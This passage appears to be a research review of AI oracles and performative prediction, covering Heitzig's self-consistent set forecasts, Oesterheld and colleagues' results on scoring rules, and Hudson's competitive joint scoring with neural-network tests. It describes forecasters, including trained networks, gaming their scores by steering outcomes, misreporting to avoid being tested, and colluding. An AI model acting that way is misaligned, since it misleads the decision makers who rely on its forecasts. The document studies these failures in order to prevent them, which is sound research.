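*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) addresses the scaffold's choice between 10%, 60% and 90%. Heitzig argues that there is nothing wrong with an oracle influencing the world, since people consult one in order to act on what they learn. The danger is *agency*, which an oracle has when each of several forecasts would come true if published and it picks one. A capable system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as a world that is easier to predict, while publishing only correct forecasts.

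Heitzig also rejects the erasure design's way of avoiding the choice, which is to have the oracle answer a counterfactual question about what would happen if nobody read its answer. The person who asked does read it, and knew when asking that they would. If the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the answer describes a situation other than the real one.

This objection is strong when the user wants to know what will happen. Investors who read that a company will earn 6 are misinformed if it earns 7.8. The objection is weaker when the user is deciding whether to act at all. Health officials who want to know how an epidemic would develop without their intervention have a reason to ask what would happen if nobody issued a warning.

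Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and a confident forecast brings in money and effort. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are fixed points, meaning that the chance of success would match the forecast. The one at 0.8 is unstable, so a slightly lower belief drifts down to 0.1 and a slightly higher one up to 0.9. If the oracle refuses to answer, the chance of success is 0.4, which Heitzig calls the *baseline*.

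His solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. Requiring only that the set contain the probability that results from announcing it is too weak. A set containing only 0.1 meets that requirement and so does a set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

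Heitzig therefore requires *strong self-consistency*. Somebody who hears a set of probabilities may narrow it down, for example to its most pessimistic value, and act on that, and the answer should still be right. So the oracle calculates the chance of success if people acted on each subset of the answer, including the empty one. A set is strongly self-consistent if these probabilities are exactly the ones in the set.

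There can be several such sets, but one is always contained in all the others. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies because enlarging a set adds subsets, which can add reactions but not remove any. The oracle reports this smallest set, called the *least fixed point*. Unlike the 1954 theorem, this argument doesn't require the reaction function to be continuous.

To calculate the set, the oracle starts with nothing and keeps adding reactions. In Heitzig's model, the founder and her investors respond to a range of probabilities roughly as they would to its midpoint, but uncertainty pulls the result towards 0.4, and a wider range pulls it further. The first rounds are:

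| Set so far | Subsets people might act on | Resulting chances of success |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | No answer; 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 0.40, 0.31 | No answer; 0.40; 0.31; both | 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.27 |

The process continues downwards until the set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below the unstable point at 0.8 and every reaction leads back towards 0.1.

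A set with many gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals. He proves that, under certain conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that people would reach if they started at the baseline and kept updating. For the start-up, this gives 10% to 40%, although the effect of uncertainty violates one of the theorem's conditions.

This neutrality leaves the founder much worse off than another true forecast would have. In Heitzig's model, if the oracle announces 10% to 40%, her chance of success becomes about 22%. An announcement of 90% would have been equally true, and she would very probably have succeeded. The rule gives the oracle no choice, but its answer still favours the future that people's reaction to silence happens to lead to. With a baseline of 0.85, the same rule would have produced an interval from 85% to 90%.

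Heitzig offers an even-handed variant that always includes the baseline and every single forecast that would come true. For the start-up, this variant gives a range of 10% to 90%, and announcing that range leads to a 41% chance of success. He regards the choice between the two rules as a modelling decision, which somebody has to make before the oracle answers.

A self-consistent answer may also be uninformative. Suppose that policy makers prevent an epidemic whenever the oracle's highest probability is above one half, and otherwise let it spread. If the oracle says nothing, there is an epidemic, so the set of probabilities starts with 1. If it announces 1, policy makers prevent the epidemic, which adds 0 to the set. The smallest strongly self-consistent set therefore contains 0 and 1, meaning that either there will certainly be an epidemic or there certainly won't. As an interval, it covers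 every possible probability.

The calculation also requires the oracle to know how people would react to every set it might announce, but outcomes can be observed only for the set it does announce. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the other sets. Decision makers have the same difficulty with options they never try.

Heitzig presents his rule as an addition to the Scientist AI. A predictor would estimate the reaction to each possible announcement and be scored only on accuracy, while a separate search would find the least fixed point. The rule could replace the way Bengio and colleagues' scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts, although their scaffold publishes a single number and Heitzig's oracle publishes a set.

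If a run on the bank has a 70% chance when the newspaper prints nothing, Heitzig's interval is 70% to 90%, provided that depositors react no more extremely to a range than to the single forecasts within it. The chance of a run would then be at least 72%. The audited scaffold would instead print 10%, which would also be true, and the bank would probably survive. To get that result, its designers have to accept a program that chooses which true forecast people see, and they have to trust whoever wrote its definition of harm.

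## When an accuracy score rewards a wrong forecast

Heitzig's rule and the audited scaffold both choose among forecasts that would come true if published. Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would usually choose none of them. Their paper brings the three lines of research together. The forecaster may be an AI oracle, a proper scoring rule sets its reward, and its forecast changes the outcome, as in performative prediction.

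### An expert who faces audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already proved a narrower result about yes-or-no events. Let b be the chance of the event if nobody publishes a forecast. In Chan's *drift* model, a published forecast p pulls the chance part of the way towards itself, as when people who expect inflation rush to buy goods and push prices up:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b.

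In the *reversion* model, a confident forecast moves the event's probability towards 50%, for example when an election favourite's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain.

Chan also lets the client audit the expert and fine them for reporting anything other than b. The audit is more likely to detect larger misreports. Even so, unless b is 0, 50% or 100%, no strictly proper scoring rule makes b the best report in either model, however large the fine. For small misreports, the gain in expected score is proportional to the size of the misreport, while the expected fine grows roughly with its square, so the gain from a small enough misreport always exceeds the expected fine.

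Suppose the chance of high inflation is 70% and a forecast moves it a quarter of the way toward the forecast figure. Under the Brier score and without audits, the expert gets the best expected score by forecasting 80%, which raises the chance only to 72.5%. If an audit catches a misreport with a probability equal to the square of its size, and the fine is two points of Brier score, the best forecast falls to 72%, which is closer to 70% but still wrong.

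Chan would fix this by paying the expert a flat fee and relying on the audits alone. The expert then has no stake in the outcome and reports b to avoid the fine. But the auditor needs some independent knowledge of b, which is what the client hired the expert to find out. Chan also concedes it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

In the reversion model, a forecast that is honest by Chan's definition can be wrong once announced. If the favourite would win with probability 80% and the expert announces 80%, the chance drops to about 69%. A forecast of about 73% would be correct once announced, but Chan counts 80% as honest and 73% as manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues instead require a forecast to be correct once published, so an honest expert reports a fixed point. They allow any reaction function and assume that the expert knows it, that the client doesn't, and that the expert reports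 whatever maximises the expected score.

### The error in the best-scoring forecast

Let G(p) be the score that an honest expert expects when the event has probability p, which is the quantity called h in the discussion of decision markets. The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that an expert who reports p when the true chance is q expects a score of

G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. On a graph, this is the height at q of the straight line that touches G at p. A rule is strictly proper if G curves upwards everywhere. The curve then lies above all of these lines, so for a fixed q the expert does best by reporting p = q.

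If the forecast affects the event, f(p) takes the place of q. At the best report, a small change in p neither raises nor lowers the expected score, unless the best report is 0 or 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) = 0,

which rearranges to

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′, the slope of the reaction function, measures how far the expert can move the event. The slope g measures how much the expert gains by moving it, and the curvature g′ measures how heavily the rule penalises errors. If the best report is 0 or 1, its error is no larger than the right side.

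For the Brier score, written as a negative number, G(p) is −p(1 − p), so g is 2p − 1 and g′ is 2. The formula becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

The error is the slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it is never more than half the steepest slope. The traffic service's reaction function has a slope of −0.5 and its best report is 42.5%, which gives an error of 0.5 × 0.075, or 3.75 percentage points.

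*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on these results, works out the corresponding limit for the logarithmic score, which developers use to train large language models. Under that score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope, less than half the limit for the Brier score. The logarithmic score also never makes it worthwhile to announce certainty about an event that remains uncertain, whereas the Brier score often does.

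The formula gives an error of zero only if the reaction function or G is flat at the fixed point. For the Brier score, G is flat at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability one, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. The class excludes curves for events that the forecast doesn't affect, and the theorem doesn't show how large the error is.

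Changing the scoring rule can't eliminate the problem. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which that probability is the only fixed point but not the best report. They start from a world in which every forecast comes true, so f(p) = p. Because G curves upwards, the expert can always find a forecast that scores better than the given one. They then change the slope of the reaction function slightly, so that only the given forecast is exactly correct. The expert's preferred forecast is now a little wrong, but it still scores better. If f(p) = 0.09 + 0.85p, for instance, only a forecast of 60% is correct, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. Announcing 100% makes the event 94% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.06.

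The earlier post compares the expert to a trader who buys shares in the event. Othman and Sandholm's success bonus is a simple example, because it in effect sells an expert who forecasts p 2p shares at a price that rises to p. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of the event f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that only a forecast of 60% is correct. An expert who stops there holds 1.2 shares. Raising the forecast to 62% adds 0.04 shares at an average price of 0.61 and raises the chance of the event to 61%. The new shares are worth exactly what they cost, but each of the old ones has gained 0.01. The expert therefore keeps buying until the forecast reaches 100%, when the true chance is 80%. The bonus worked for an adviser who could influence only which option somebody took, but it rewards an expert who can influence the event itself for using the forecast to make the event more likely.

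### A nearly accurate forecast can be far from the correct one

The expert can have a large effect even when the error is small. If the slope of the reaction function never exceeds L, and L is below 1, there is a single fixed point, and the distance between the best report and that point is at most 1/(1 − L) times the report's error. When L is close to 1, this limit is too large to be useful.

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the only fixed point is 80%. Below that, the reaction function has a slope of 0.97, so a forecast of 0 leads to a true chance of 2.4%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.16 for the correct forecast of 80% and 0.024 for a forecast of 0, so the expert would announce that the event can't happen. That forecast would be off by only 2.4 percentage points, and anyone who checked the expert's record would find it excellent, even though the expert would have turned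 a likely event into a very unlikely one.

### Scoring rules that force the error down

For yes-or-no events, a client who knows an upper bound L on the steepness of the reaction function can make the error as small as they like by choosing a scoring rule for which g/g′ is small everywhere. With the exponential function G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, g/g′ is 1/K at every probability, so the error is at most L/K. If L is 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error within one percentage point.

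Under this rule, the cost of a given misreport grows exponentially with the true probability. With K at 50, it is about 4,900 times higher at 67% than at 50%. If a misreport cost the expert one cent when the true probability was 10%, the same misreport would cost over two quadrillion dollars at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI system trained on such a score might forecast much less accurately at low probabilities, where errors have little effect on its score.

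They also proved that any rule that guarantees very small errors must have stakes that vary exponentially, even among moderate probabilities. With slopes of up to 0.5 and a maximum error of a tenth of a percentage point, under their formula, the stakes must vary by a factor of more than 600 million between 25% and 75%. For a maximum error of one percentage point, the formula gives a factor below 1, which any rule satisfies, so a more practical rule might exist for clients who can accept errors of that size.

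With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle instead of a line, and G is a bowl above it. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every such bowl has a stretch of contour line (a line of constant G) along which the direction of steepest ascent hardly turns. A misreport along this stretch by itself barely lowers the expert's expected score. They constructed a reaction function under which moving the forecast sideways along the contour moves the true probabilities uphill, where the expert's score is higher. With only two outcomes, the forecast can't move sideways because all possible forecasts lie on a line.

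The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the reaction, but the proven minimum is small. If the true probabilities move at most half as far as the forecast does, that minimum is about half a percentage point. The theorem rules out perfect repairs, but a client might find an error of that size acceptable. The theorem doesn't show how close to this minimum any rule can get.

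### The bank run under different scoring rules

The newspaper's three fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining reaches 60% only if it starts exactly there, and otherwise it leads to 10% or 90%. No strictly proper rule gives 60% the best score of the three, because an upward-curving G is always higher at one of the outer points than at a point between them. The Brier score ranks 10% and 90% equally. But the newspaper can print any number, and which number scores best depends on the rule. The exponential rules in the table use K = 125, which keeps the error within one percentage point for this reaction function.

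| Scoring rule | Best forecast to print | Chance of a run that then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 100% | 94.6% |
| Logarithmic | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| Exponential, with G rising as a run becomes likelier | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Exponential, with G falling as a run becomes likelier | 9.5% | 9.8% |

The exponential rules make the newspaper nearly honest, but whether the bank survives depends on which of the two the designer picks. A designer who knows that a run is bad can pick the last one, much as Othman and Sandholm's client had to know what counted as success. Under that rule, the penalty for a given misreport would be about 10^43 times as large at 10% as at 90%, so nobody could use it in practice.

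### Errors in simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated which reports score best in simulated worlds, mainly with the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line reaction functions with slopes between 0 and 1. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error they found was as large as the theorem allows. At higher slopes the largest error fell, because the line gets closer to the diagonal, where every forecast is correct, and because a forecast can't go below 0 or above 100%. For example, with a slope of 0.9 and a fixed point at 50%, a forecast of 100% makes the event 95% likely, so the forecast is wrong by only five percentage points even though it is 50 points from the correct forecast.

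For events with five outcomes, they made each world from five randomly drawn sets of probabilities. The true probabilities were an average of these sets, weighted by the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 in which the calculation took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean error was 0.100 and the mean distance between the best report and the fixed point was 0.152. Both are straight-line distances between two lists of five probabilities, so overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven would give an error of about 0.10. Half of the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138.

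The theoretical limits were much looser here than for yes-or-no events. The limit based only on the strength of the reaction exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average, about five times too high. A second limit, which also uses the report's distance from equal odds on all outcomes, was only 0.064 too high on average. But a client can calculate it only after seeing the report, so it can't help the client decide beforehand whether to trust the expert. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal odds (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31).

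These averages come from simulated worlds where forecasts have a lot of influence, probably more than most real forecasts do. Changing a forecast from certainty in one outcome to certainty in another replaces one random set of probabilities with an unrelated one. The simulations show that large errors don't require a carefully constructed example, but they don't estimate how wrong a real oracle would be.

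### Forecasters that don't count their own influence

The expert in these theorems misreports because the score depends on both the forecast and its effect. A forecaster that takes the current chance of the event as given and only tries to match it has no incentive to misreport. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, examines several procedures of this kind, and the 2023 paper includes their results. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast for a given chance is that chance itself, so a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

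Retraining then amounts to replacing the forecast p with f(p) again and again, which converges if the slope of the reaction function is always between −1 and 1. A gentler method is to adjust the forecast a little after each outcome, in the direction that would have improved the score for that outcome. The average adjustment is proportional to

g′(p)(f(p) − p),

which moves the forecast towards the chance it has just produced and is zero only at a fixed point. This is the derivative used to find the expert's best report, but without the steering term f′(p)g(p). The steering term is missing because the program compares its forecast with an outcome that has already happened, and doesn't calculate how another forecast would have changed that outcome.

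Small adjustments can also work where full retraining doesn't. For the drivers whose reaction function is f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining alternates between two forecasts forever, but small enough steps lead to 50%. Treutlein and Hudson proved that such steps settle at a nearby fixed point whenever the reaction function's slope there is below 1, even if it is steeply negative.

Some common training methods bring the steering term back. *Policy gradients* make a program more likely to repeat forecasts that earned high scores, and those scores include any benefit from changing the event. A program that tries forecasts at random and learns the average score of each will also end up with the best-scoring forecast, which is usually not a fixed point. Developers can get the same result if they train each forecaster in a safe way but choose the training settings by the total score. It is still unknown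 whether a large trained network would behave like the optimising expert. Krueger and colleagues saw small learners do so under some training methods, and Hudson reduced such behaviour in a toy model by changing its training objective.

Learning methods that minimise *regret* can also lead to accurate forecasts, depending on how regret is defined. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast every day, and its regret is the gap between its score and that of a rival who knows the chance that the newspaper's forecast has produced. Under the Brier score, the expected regret each day is (p − f(p))², the squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues proved, under some continuity conditions, that average regret shrinks to zero exactly when average error does. In the bank example, printing 100% every day gives the lowest penalty but leaves a regret of about 0.003 a day, while printing 10% leaves none. In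 2022 Jagadeesan and colleagues had used a different definition, which compares the forecaster's score with the score the rival would have received if its own forecast had been published. Under that definition, only a forecaster that approaches the performatively optimal forecast has no regret in the long run.

A market can also produce nearly correct forecasts if every trader holds a small share of the capital. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast and is scored on it, but the public sees only an average weighted by the traders' capital. A trader with a share w of the capital can move the event only w times as far as a lone expert could, so the limit on the error is multiplied by w. With 100 equal traders, the Brier score and a slope of 0.5, no trader's forecast is wrong by more than a quarter of a percentage point in equilibrium. If one trader is large, that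 trader still gains by misreporting, and the small traders' forecasts are more accurate than the market's. The result also requires a smooth reaction function. In a decision market that always takes the best-looking option, the decision switches abruptly when one price overtakes another, so even a small trader can sometimes change which option is chosen.

None of these methods favours a good fixed point over a bad one. Treutlein and Hudson still think it is safer for a system's starting point to determine which one it reaches than for the system to choose the one that suits its own goal. They would trust such a system most when there is only one fixed point and it is safe, but they think the safest oracle is one that predicts only things it can't influence.

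## Asking what would happen under each response

A forecast of an epidemic changes the epidemic only because somebody responds to it. If policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large epidemic is above one half, no single number can be right. Boeken and colleagues therefore use two forecasts, one for the chance of a large epidemic with distancing and one for the chance without it. In their simplified example, the correct forecasts are 0% and 100%. Policy makers who see both impose distancing, and the epidemic dies out as forecast. The other forecast is also right, because there would have been an epidemic without distancing. Publishing the two forecasts affects what policy makers do, but not the probability of an epidemic under either response.

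Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts, one for each possible response, a *conditional forecast*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes one when it projects temperatures under different air pollution scenarios. Hudson starts from the same idea in *Joint Scoring Rules*, whose final version appeared at a 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

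### When a correct forecast is guaranteed

The two epidemic forecasts work because the forecast can affect the epidemic only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues express this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. One arrow runs from the forecast to the policy and another from the policy to the epidemic. The policy *separates* the forecast from the outcome, which means that the forecast adds no information about the epidemic for anyone who knows the policy.

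They proved that every world that fits a given graph has a correct conditional forecast if and only if the conditioning variables separate the forecast from the outcome. With separation, the chance of an epidemic under each policy doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster only has to report it. Without separation, at least one world that fits the graph makes every forecast false. Suppose some people read the forecast and stay at home whatever the policy is. The forecast then also affects the outcome through their reactions, which could make every possible forecast false. A correct forecast may still exist, as it did in the traffic example, which had a fixed point at 40% without any conditioning. But the graph guarantees one only if the forecaster also conditions on how many people stay at home.

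A hidden common cause can also break the separation. Suppose policy makers respond both to the forecast and to confidential hospital reports. If they impose distancing after a mild forecast, the reports were probably alarming. The chance of an epidemic given distancing then depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues concede that separation may be hard to justify in practice.

### Why the forecaster may still mislead

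Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Retraining on the results would make a single forecast swing back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster who wanted the best Brier score would announce exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the unit to withhold extra care. The expected penalty would be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast above 70%.

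With conditional forecasts, the forecaster can honestly answer that the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. But the uncertainty term f(1 − f) is 0.09 at a risk of 90% and 0.16 at 20%, so the forecaster scores better if the unit withholds the care. The forecaster can bring this about by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. As in Othman and Sandholm's example with two options, nobody can then check the false claim, because the unit never gives the extra care.

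Under other decision rules, the forecaster can gain even by misreporting the chance of success of the option that the decision maker takes. Boeken and colleagues use the same two options, with A succeeding 50% of the time and B 25%, but now the decision maker takes B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25, because the decision maker takes A. If the forecaster instead reports 40% for both, the decision maker takes B and the expected score rises to −0.21, although the forecast for B is 15 percentage points too high. Misreporting still gives a higher expected score if the decision maker ignores the forecasts a third of the time and tosses a coin.

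They proved more generally that no ordinary scoring rule makes a correct forecast the forecaster's best choice under every decision rule. The theorem applies to any scoring rule that sometimes gives a higher score to a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event than to a correct forecast of a hard one, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do. The proof constructs a decision maker who chooses the easy-to-forecast option only after hearing one particular wrong forecast about it.

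### Scoring forecasters against one another

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters report on every option. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives their own score for the option taken, minus the average score of the others. Suppose there are two forecasters, who report p and r for an option whose true chance is f. Under the Brier score, the first one's expected pay is

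−[(p − f)² + f(1 − f)] + [(r − f)² + f(1 − f)]

= (r − f)² − (p − f)².

The uncertainty term cancels because an option whose outcome is easy to predict helps both forecasters equally. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever option the decision maker takes, so neither gains by influencing the choice.

The decision maker also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and picks the one that looks best. Suppose one forecaster in the intensive care unit claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, while the other honestly reports 20%. The unit uses the 20% figure and provides the care, and the liar expects to lose 0.75², or about 0.56. If both forecasters claimed 95%, the unit would withhold the care and each would expect zero. But either could gain 0.56 by telling the truth, because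 the unit would then provide the care, which would test the other's false forecast.

Hudson's proof covers any number of options and forecasters. It concerns *equilibria*, which are sets of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone:

- An honest forecaster expects at least zero, whatever the others report. Since the payments always add up to zero, everyone expects exactly zero in equilibrium.
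- Suppose exaggeration makes some option look better than the best option really is. The decision maker takes an exaggerated option. At least one forecaster could report the truth about it without changing the choice, because another's exaggeration would keep it on top. That forecaster would then expect more than zero, so this isn't an equilibrium.
- Suppose somebody understates the best option. Another forecaster could report the truth about it, which would get it chosen, and would again expect more than zero.

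In every equilibrium of Hudson's scheme, the decision maker takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. Othman and Sandholm had shown that no symmetric rule can achieve this with one forecaster. Their success bonus achieves it by building the decision maker's preferences into the payment, whereas Hudson's scheme only requires the decision maker to compare the forecasts.

Forecasters have no reason to lie about rejected options, and a large enough lie would be risky. Suppose A would succeed 50% of the time and B 40%, and one forecaster reports 20% for B. A second forecaster could then get B chosen by reporting 51% for it. The first would be wrong by 20 percentage points and the second by only 11, so the second would profit. With two forecasters and the Brier score, an equilibrium forecast for a rejected option can't be wrong by more than the gap between that option's chance of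 success and the best option's, so the forecast for a close runner-up is fairly reliable.

Hudson also describes a rule that makes honest forecasts strictly best for every option. The decision maker takes an option on which the forecasters disagree, or the best option if they agree on all of them. But this works only if all the forecasters know the exact probabilities. If their reports contained slight errors, they would disagree about every option, and the choice would not depend on what the decision maker wants.

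A decision maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average all of them. With two forecasters, this also works for anyone who maximises an expected value, but with three it can fail. Suppose A would succeed 90% of the time and B 60%, but all three forecasters report 0% for A and 60% for B. Even if one of them changed their report to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages would be 33% and 40%, so the decision maker would still choose B. Two of them acting together could get A chosen and profit from the third one's error. Hudson proved that averaging works with any number of forecasters if groups can cooperate like this. Another solution is to pick one forecaster at random and take the option that looks best in their report.

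A uniqueness theorem shows that this kind of competition is necessary. Any symmetric scoring rule that creates these incentives under some decision rule must give each forecaster a proper score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from a term that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them into an AI system's training.

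A forecast that covers many possible outcomes may be too long for a person to read. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) adapts the scheme to simplified forecasts. One forecaster proposes a simplified version, and the other either gives figures for it or proposes a different one. Under certain conditions, the second forecaster accepts the first one's version in equilibrium, and both are honest about the option the decision maker takes.

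### What the forecasters have to know

Hudson's theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, so the theorems are consistent with Othman and Sandholm's proof that traders can always find some prices worth manipulating in a decision market.

A trader's expected pay in a decision market has the same formula, with the old price in place of the rival's report. In the earlier example, a trader gained about 0.20 by pushing B's price from 0.3 to 0.81, past its true chance of 0.75. Under Hudson's scheme, the 0.3 would be the report of a rival who knows the truth and would lose that 0.20. The rival would do better to report 0.75, and the trader would then lose slightly by overshooting. A wrong price like 0.3 can therefore occur in a market, where an earlier trader may have set it by mistake, but not in Hudson's equilibria.

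If the rival doesn't know B's true chance and sincerely reports 0.3, the manipulation works again. At the extreme, a rival who knows nothing reports 0.5 for everything, so the informed forecaster receives an ordinary Brier score plus a constant and can gain by steering the decision maker towards predictable options.

In the project's final grant report on the funding site Manifund, Hudson writes that the project met every goal except extending the scheme to forecasters with private information. Hudson thinks a solution is unlikely to exist without further, unrealistic assumptions. Hudson also writes that decision markets can be structured to avoid the problem too, but cut this result from the paper for space.

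One way to give the forecasters the same information is to use two copies of one AI model. But each copy must treat the other's report as fixed. A copy that expects the other to match any report it makes will expect a score of zero whether its report is true or false, so it has no reason to be honest.

Collusion raises a similar difficulty. Forecasters can't increase or reduce their total pay by lying together, because the total is always zero. If two forecasters wanted the intensive care unit to withhold care for some other reason, they could both claim that care is harmful. The only deterrent would be the 0.56 that either could gain by breaking the agreement.

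Oesterheld and Conitzer split the work between a recommender and a forecaster, and the two don't need to know the same things because they don't compete. But unlike Hudson's scheme, theirs requires the decision maker to measure the benefit and pay out part of it.

### Searching many options and choosing at random

Conditional forecasts completely remove the forecaster's influence only if they describe each response in enough detail. A diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant, but not each dish, may still order a different dish because of the forecast. Covering every detail could require an enormous number of options.

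Hudson's solution is to split the options in half and ask what would happen if the decision maker chose from each half. The decision maker keeps the better half and repeats the process. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons. The last comparison is between two single options, so the main theorem ensures honest forecasts there. The forecasters know that the better of those two will win, so a forecast for the pair is a forecast for its better member. The same reasoning keeps forecasts honest for groups of four, eight and so on.

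A single comparison can be enough if another forecaster, paid only for accuracy, first predicts which option the decision maker will take. The decision maker then compares that option with all the others as a group. Naming a worse option wouldn't help this forecaster, because the decision maker would reject it after the comparison. Both methods reduce the number of comparisons the decision maker makes, but the forecasters still have to work out the best option in each group.

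Hudson also extends the scheme to decision makers who choose partly at random, for example because they want reliable forecasts for several options. The draw must meet three conditions:

- A better forecast for an option never removes that option from the draw.
- A worse forecast for an option never removes any other option.
- Changing the forecast for an excluded option doesn't affect the odds, as long as the option stays excluded.

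If the decision maker also uses the most favourable forecast for each option, the forecasts for all options in the draw are honest in equilibrium, and the odds are the same as if the decision maker knew the truth. Chen and colleagues' scheme required every option to have some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker had to divide the scores by the exact probabilities. Here, a hospital could leave dangerous treatments out of the draw. It also wouldn't need to divide the scores, because each forecaster expects zero from every option in the draw and so gains nothing by changing the odds.

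### Tests with small neural networks

Hudson tested the scheme in a simulated environment with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences chose actions at random but was more likely to pick those that the forecasts favoured.

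Other networks learned to forecast the outcomes under a logarithmic score. Hudson let the training algorithm calculate how each forecast would affect the decision, so ordinary training directly rewarded steering. Hudson compared ordinary training with two versions of the competitive score. In one, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a slightly different forecast of its own, made with some of its units randomly switched off (dropout).

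With ordinary training, the networks became the most accurate about the action taken, but their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself because the worse a network's forecast for an action, the more it gains by keeping the decision maker from taking that action and testing the forecast. With either competitive score, both kinds of accuracy improved and the benefit kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

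In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer and tried to train this out of them. One method was to stop the training algorithm from counting the forecast's effect on the decision. Competition against an identical copy had nearly the same effect, because the payment is the difference between two equal scores. It is zero for every action, so changing the odds of the actions can't increase it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further, and gave the decision maker more benefit. Its advantage was statistically significant over the first method but not over the identical copy. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes the action they disagree about, which helps training undo the learned steering.

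The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more forecasters, trained the networks on historical data first or limited the choice to actions with above-median benefit. According to the Manifund report, private information made no difference in this environment either. These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out cases like the decision-market example, where a forecaster knows that a rival is badly wrong about one option.

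### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions for a single forecaster. The first assumes that the decision maker always takes the option with the highest expected benefit according to the forecasts. As with paying for a recommendation, giving the forecaster the resulting benefit leads to the best choice but doesn't reward accurate forecasts.

They therefore add a strictly proper score that is too small to change which option is most profitable for the forecaster. Both the benefit and the score run from 0 to 1. The decision maker multiplies the score by a number Δ, which they must know to be smaller than the gap in expected benefit between any two options. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 25%, and the benefit is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gap is 0.25 and Δ could be 0.2. If the score is one minus the Brier penalty, an honest forecaster expects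 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Reporting 60% for A lowers this to 0.648, and a forecaster whose lie leads the decision maker to choose B can expect at most 0.4125.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem against rewarding such detail doesn't apply here, because it depends on options that are almost equally good, and a known minimum gap between the options rules that out. Boeken and colleagues suggest that such a gap may exist when the choice is whether to take a risky but potentially very rewarding action, such as having a dangerous operation. If the gap is smaller than the assumed minimum, Δ, the forecaster might recommend the worse option, but the decision maker loses at most Δ in expected benefit.

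This solution makes the forecaster honest only about the option that the decision maker takes.

### Scoring only the error

The other solution still rewards accuracy but stops rewarding the forecaster for making outcomes easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues drop the uncertainty term from the Brier penalty and penalize the forecaster only by an estimate of the error term, (p − f)². The estimate has to be *unbiased*, meaning that it equals (p − f)² on average.

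One outcome isn't enough for this. The average of any payment based on a single yes-or-no outcome is a straight line as a function of f, whereas the squared error is a curve. Two independent outcomes under the same forecast and the same response are enough. Let each outcome y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For two cases, Boeken and colleagues' formula reduces to

penalty = (p − y₁)(p − y₂).

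Each factor is p − f on average. Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is (p − f)².

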